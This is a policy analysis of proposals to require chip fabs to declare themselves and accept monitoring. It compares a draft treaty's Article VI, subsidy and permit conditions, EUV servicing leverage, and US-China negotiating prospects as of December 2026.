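From December 2027, a related US law will bar federal agencies from buying certain electronics containing chips from SMIC, CXMT or the Chinese memory maker YMTC. That law excludes companies by name, whereas a declaration rule would accept chips from any plant that reported properly. Neither rule would have much effect on Chinese buyers of Huawei's chips, or on SpaceX and Tesla if they used Terafab's output themselves. Buyers are also unlikely to turn away accelerators while supply is short.

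Inspection access could be part of a fab's design. The IAEA publishes guidelines for designing nuclear plants so that inspections are easier and cheaper. A chip fab could have a counting station at its exit, a monitored room for destroying rejected dies, and a route for inspectors that avoids confidential equipment. If these cost $20 million, they would add 0.1% to the cost of a $20 billion fab.

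The host government could use building permits to require features that make a fab easier to inspect, or the owner could adopt them voluntarily. The features would last as long as the building, but the guidelines for them would have to be published before construction. Guidelines published in 2028 would come too late for almost every fab in the forecast. Building a fab with these features also wouldn't oblige any government to let inspectors in.

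### Article VI of a draft agreement

A draft treaty clause on chip plants already exists as Article VI of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published in November 2025. The full agreement would stop development of AI that is much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The US and China would be the first members of its Executive Council.

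The main terms of Article VI are:

- A technical body coordinates the monitoring of plants that make AI chips or might make them. Monitoring begins with the fabrication of logic and HBM, and continues through testing, packaging and sale until the chips are in a declared data center.
- If tracking at a plant isn't feasible or isn't in place, the plant must stop making AI chips until the technical body accepts its arrangements.
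- Members can normally sell AI chips to one another. Every transfer of AI chipmaking equipment, even inside one country, needs the consensus of the Executive Council.
- Members normally refuse to sell either chips or equipment to non-members.
- The Council may limit the total number of AI chips made each year.

Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly than AI chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a plant can keep producing for many. They worry that a state could join, build up its own supply chain and then withdraw.

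Article VI does not require states or companies to declare their plants. Another article gives members 120 days to register their larger groups of AI chips, with updates at least every 90 days, but Article VI has no such register or deadline for fabs. It also leaves the definition of a production facility and the methods of monitoring to an unwritten annex. To work as a declaration duty, it would need a clause stating who must report a new plant and when. The owner's first order for major equipment would be a sensible trigger, since it usually comes long before production.

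The draft cites the INF Treaty as a precedent. For thirteen years, the treaty let inspectors watch the exits of certain former missile plants, weigh large vehicles and x-ray some of them. Chips are much easier to smuggle out than missiles. In the earlier yield example, the 12,000 good dies that a fab hid each month would weigh about 17 kilograms, so inspectors would have to count dies inside the plant.

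### Three test cases

The first case is the 3 nm fab in Tainan that TSMC announced in October 2026. Article VI would cover it during construction because it might make AI chips, and the fab's own records should make tracking fairly simple. If tracking wasn't ready when the fab opened in 2028, TSMC could still make phone chips there.

Equipping a plant in Taiwan would be much harder. The EUV machines would come from the Netherlands, and each transfer would need the Council's consensus, so China could veto tools for Taiwan. If Taiwan didn't count as a member, other members would normally refuse to sell it the machines. Article VI would therefore need a special arrangement for Taiwan, perhaps like the IAEA's, and automatic approval of tools for plants that already accept monitoring.

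Article VI suits Rapidus better. The company's pilot line would qualify as a plant that might make AI chips, so monitoring could start well before its first data-center chips, which are due in April 2028 at the earliest. Rapidus could also sell its simpler chips while inspectors completed their arrangements. But it would need the Council's approval for the machines it needs to expand beyond its first line. The draft's research restrictions also cover advances in making AI chips, which would hinder Rapidus's plan for a 1.4 nm fab.

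The agreement's effect on a Chinese fab with Chinese tools depends almost entirely on whether China joins. If it does, the fab would face monitoring, and the US could veto a sale from a Shanghai toolmaker to SMIC. If it doesn't, members could withhold chips and foreign equipment, but a fab with Chinese scanners and a Chinese source of HBM could keep operating. The forecast gives China a 35% chance of having a full supply chain of this kind by 2030.

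The three cases suggest separating the duty to report from the power to stop production or block equipment. A state might accept monitoring of its fabs while rejecting a rival's veto over every new machine. Scher and colleagues need the stronger powers because they want to halt a technology, but an agreement only to count chips doesn't need them.

### Objections to an early duty

Chipmakers would object that declarations reveal trade secrets. Inspectors need yields and customer orders to match wafers with finished chips, and both are valuable to competitors. The authority could let companies report directly to inspectors instead of to one another, keep plant-level figures confidential, and publish only national totals. Leaks would still be possible, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

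Reporting costs would fall more heavily on newcomers, but they should be manageable. If compliance cost Rapidus $10 million a year, that would add about $140 per wafer on its planned first line, or less than 1% of the price of a $20,000 wafer. Delay is a bigger danger. If Rapidus had to wait three months for approval before selling its wafers, it could lose about $360 million in revenue. The authority should therefore start its review during pilot production and finish within a fixed time.

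Sovereignty is a harder problem. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which the openness needed to prove compliance may make a state less secure. Chip fabs can have military customers, and governments may suspect that inspectors will ask for more access once inside. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests checking that fabs make only authorized chip designs, which goes well beyond counting. The draft agreement permits less intrusive checks at sensitive data centers, but Article VI has no equivalent for fabs. Separate production areas for military chips would help at some plants. If a government refused all visits, the authority would have to rely on records from suppliers and packagers.

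Finally, conditions on tools could push states to make their own, as export controls may have done in China. A condition that only requires reporting should have a much smaller effect than a ban, because filing reports is far cheaper than developing EUV lithography. This objection is stronger against Article VI, because a foreign veto over equipment would give any government a reason to want its own suppliers. China already has that reason, so a reporting condition would add little to its incentive.

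### What China could gain or lose

China's largest possible gain is access to foreign chips. Under Article VI, members could normally sell China Nvidia accelerators, provided they went into monitored data centers. By Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, even a tenth of Nvidia's production would give China more than twice the computing power that Huawei does. Members might also sell it HBM, which is scarcer there than logic dies. China would also receive the same information about American fabs that it gave about its own.

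On the other side, a declaration could give the US a list of targets. The US moved to stop tool shipments to Hua Hong's Fab 6 only a month after Reuters reported the plant's 7 nm plans. A declaration from Huawei might also expose smuggled memory or restricted equipment. Chinese officials can see that even talks reveal information. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former American officials' view that AI safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

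The draft's production caps and research limits could leave SMIC several generations behind TSMC for as long as the agreement lasted, so China is more likely to accept a narrow exchange, in which it declares its plants and receives chips or HBM, than the whole of Article VI. The US would have to promise not to use the declarations to choose new targets for export controls, and China would have little reason to trust that promise at first. The two countries could begin with the locations and capacities of plants that are already publicly known, and leave output figures until later.

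### Where politics stands in December 2026

Governments are talking about AI risks much more than they were a year ago, but none of the main initiatives would require anyone to declare a chip plant.

In September, the US and China agreed to set up what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that it was to meet by November. Official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on the launch in November.

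BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen on November 19, just after the US tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China. The tighter limits make a deal trading chips for declarations seem unlikely soon, although the US could offer to ease them as part of one.

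Britain wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails, which cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use, but don't mention chips or fabs. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, so it could still include hardware in them. British legislation is unlikely to come first, because the government is putting international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

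*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Congress's three serious proposals on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the US Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering hardware. Its sponsors announced an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The current draft would let a federal agency limit the growth of "inputs to the development of frontier models", which could include chips. But that duty would fall on AI developers, not chipmakers, and most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

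Interest in tracing chips may grow. Hashim and colleagues describe hostile hearings in early December about Nvidia chips diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. But the hearings concern chips that have already been sold, and Congress could respond by tightening export rules instead of requiring reports from fabs.

A binding international duty to declare chip plants has perhaps a one in ten chance of being in force by the end of 2028. A national reporting condition is more likely, because one government can adopt it alone.

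### How long each instrument would keep its hold

The estimates below combine the forecast opening dates with the weaknesses of each instrument.

| Instrument | When it would need to start | How long it would probably work |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty clause | By 2028 to cover most new plants from their opening | Into the 2030s, while the main host states remain members |
| Subsidy condition | Before the government commits the money | About ten years, if the contract sets that term |
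| Tariff quota | Once a broad US chip tariff exists | While the tariff lasts and the company needs duty-free imports |
| Building permit | Before construction | Mostly until the plant opens |
| EUV sales and servicing | Any time, if servicing is included | At least to 2030, and probably to the mid-2030s |
| Other foreign tools for Chinese fabs | 2027 | Weaker from about 2028, with little effect by the early 2030s |
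| Purchase rules | About 2028, if shortages ease | Through 2030 outside China |
| Inspection access in new fabs | By the end of 2027 for plants that matter by 2030 | Decades, if the host government allows visits |

EUV servicing provides the most dependable leverage outside China, because no other company is close to replacing ASML. The estimate for other tools is less certain because it depends on how quickly Chinese toolmakers can expand.

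An offer of HBM to China would lose its value sooner, probably from late 2028, as CXMT's output grows. If the US and its allies want to trade HBM for declarations, their best opportunity is the next 18 to 24 months. For most of that time, the three leading memory makers will not have enough HBM for their existing customers.
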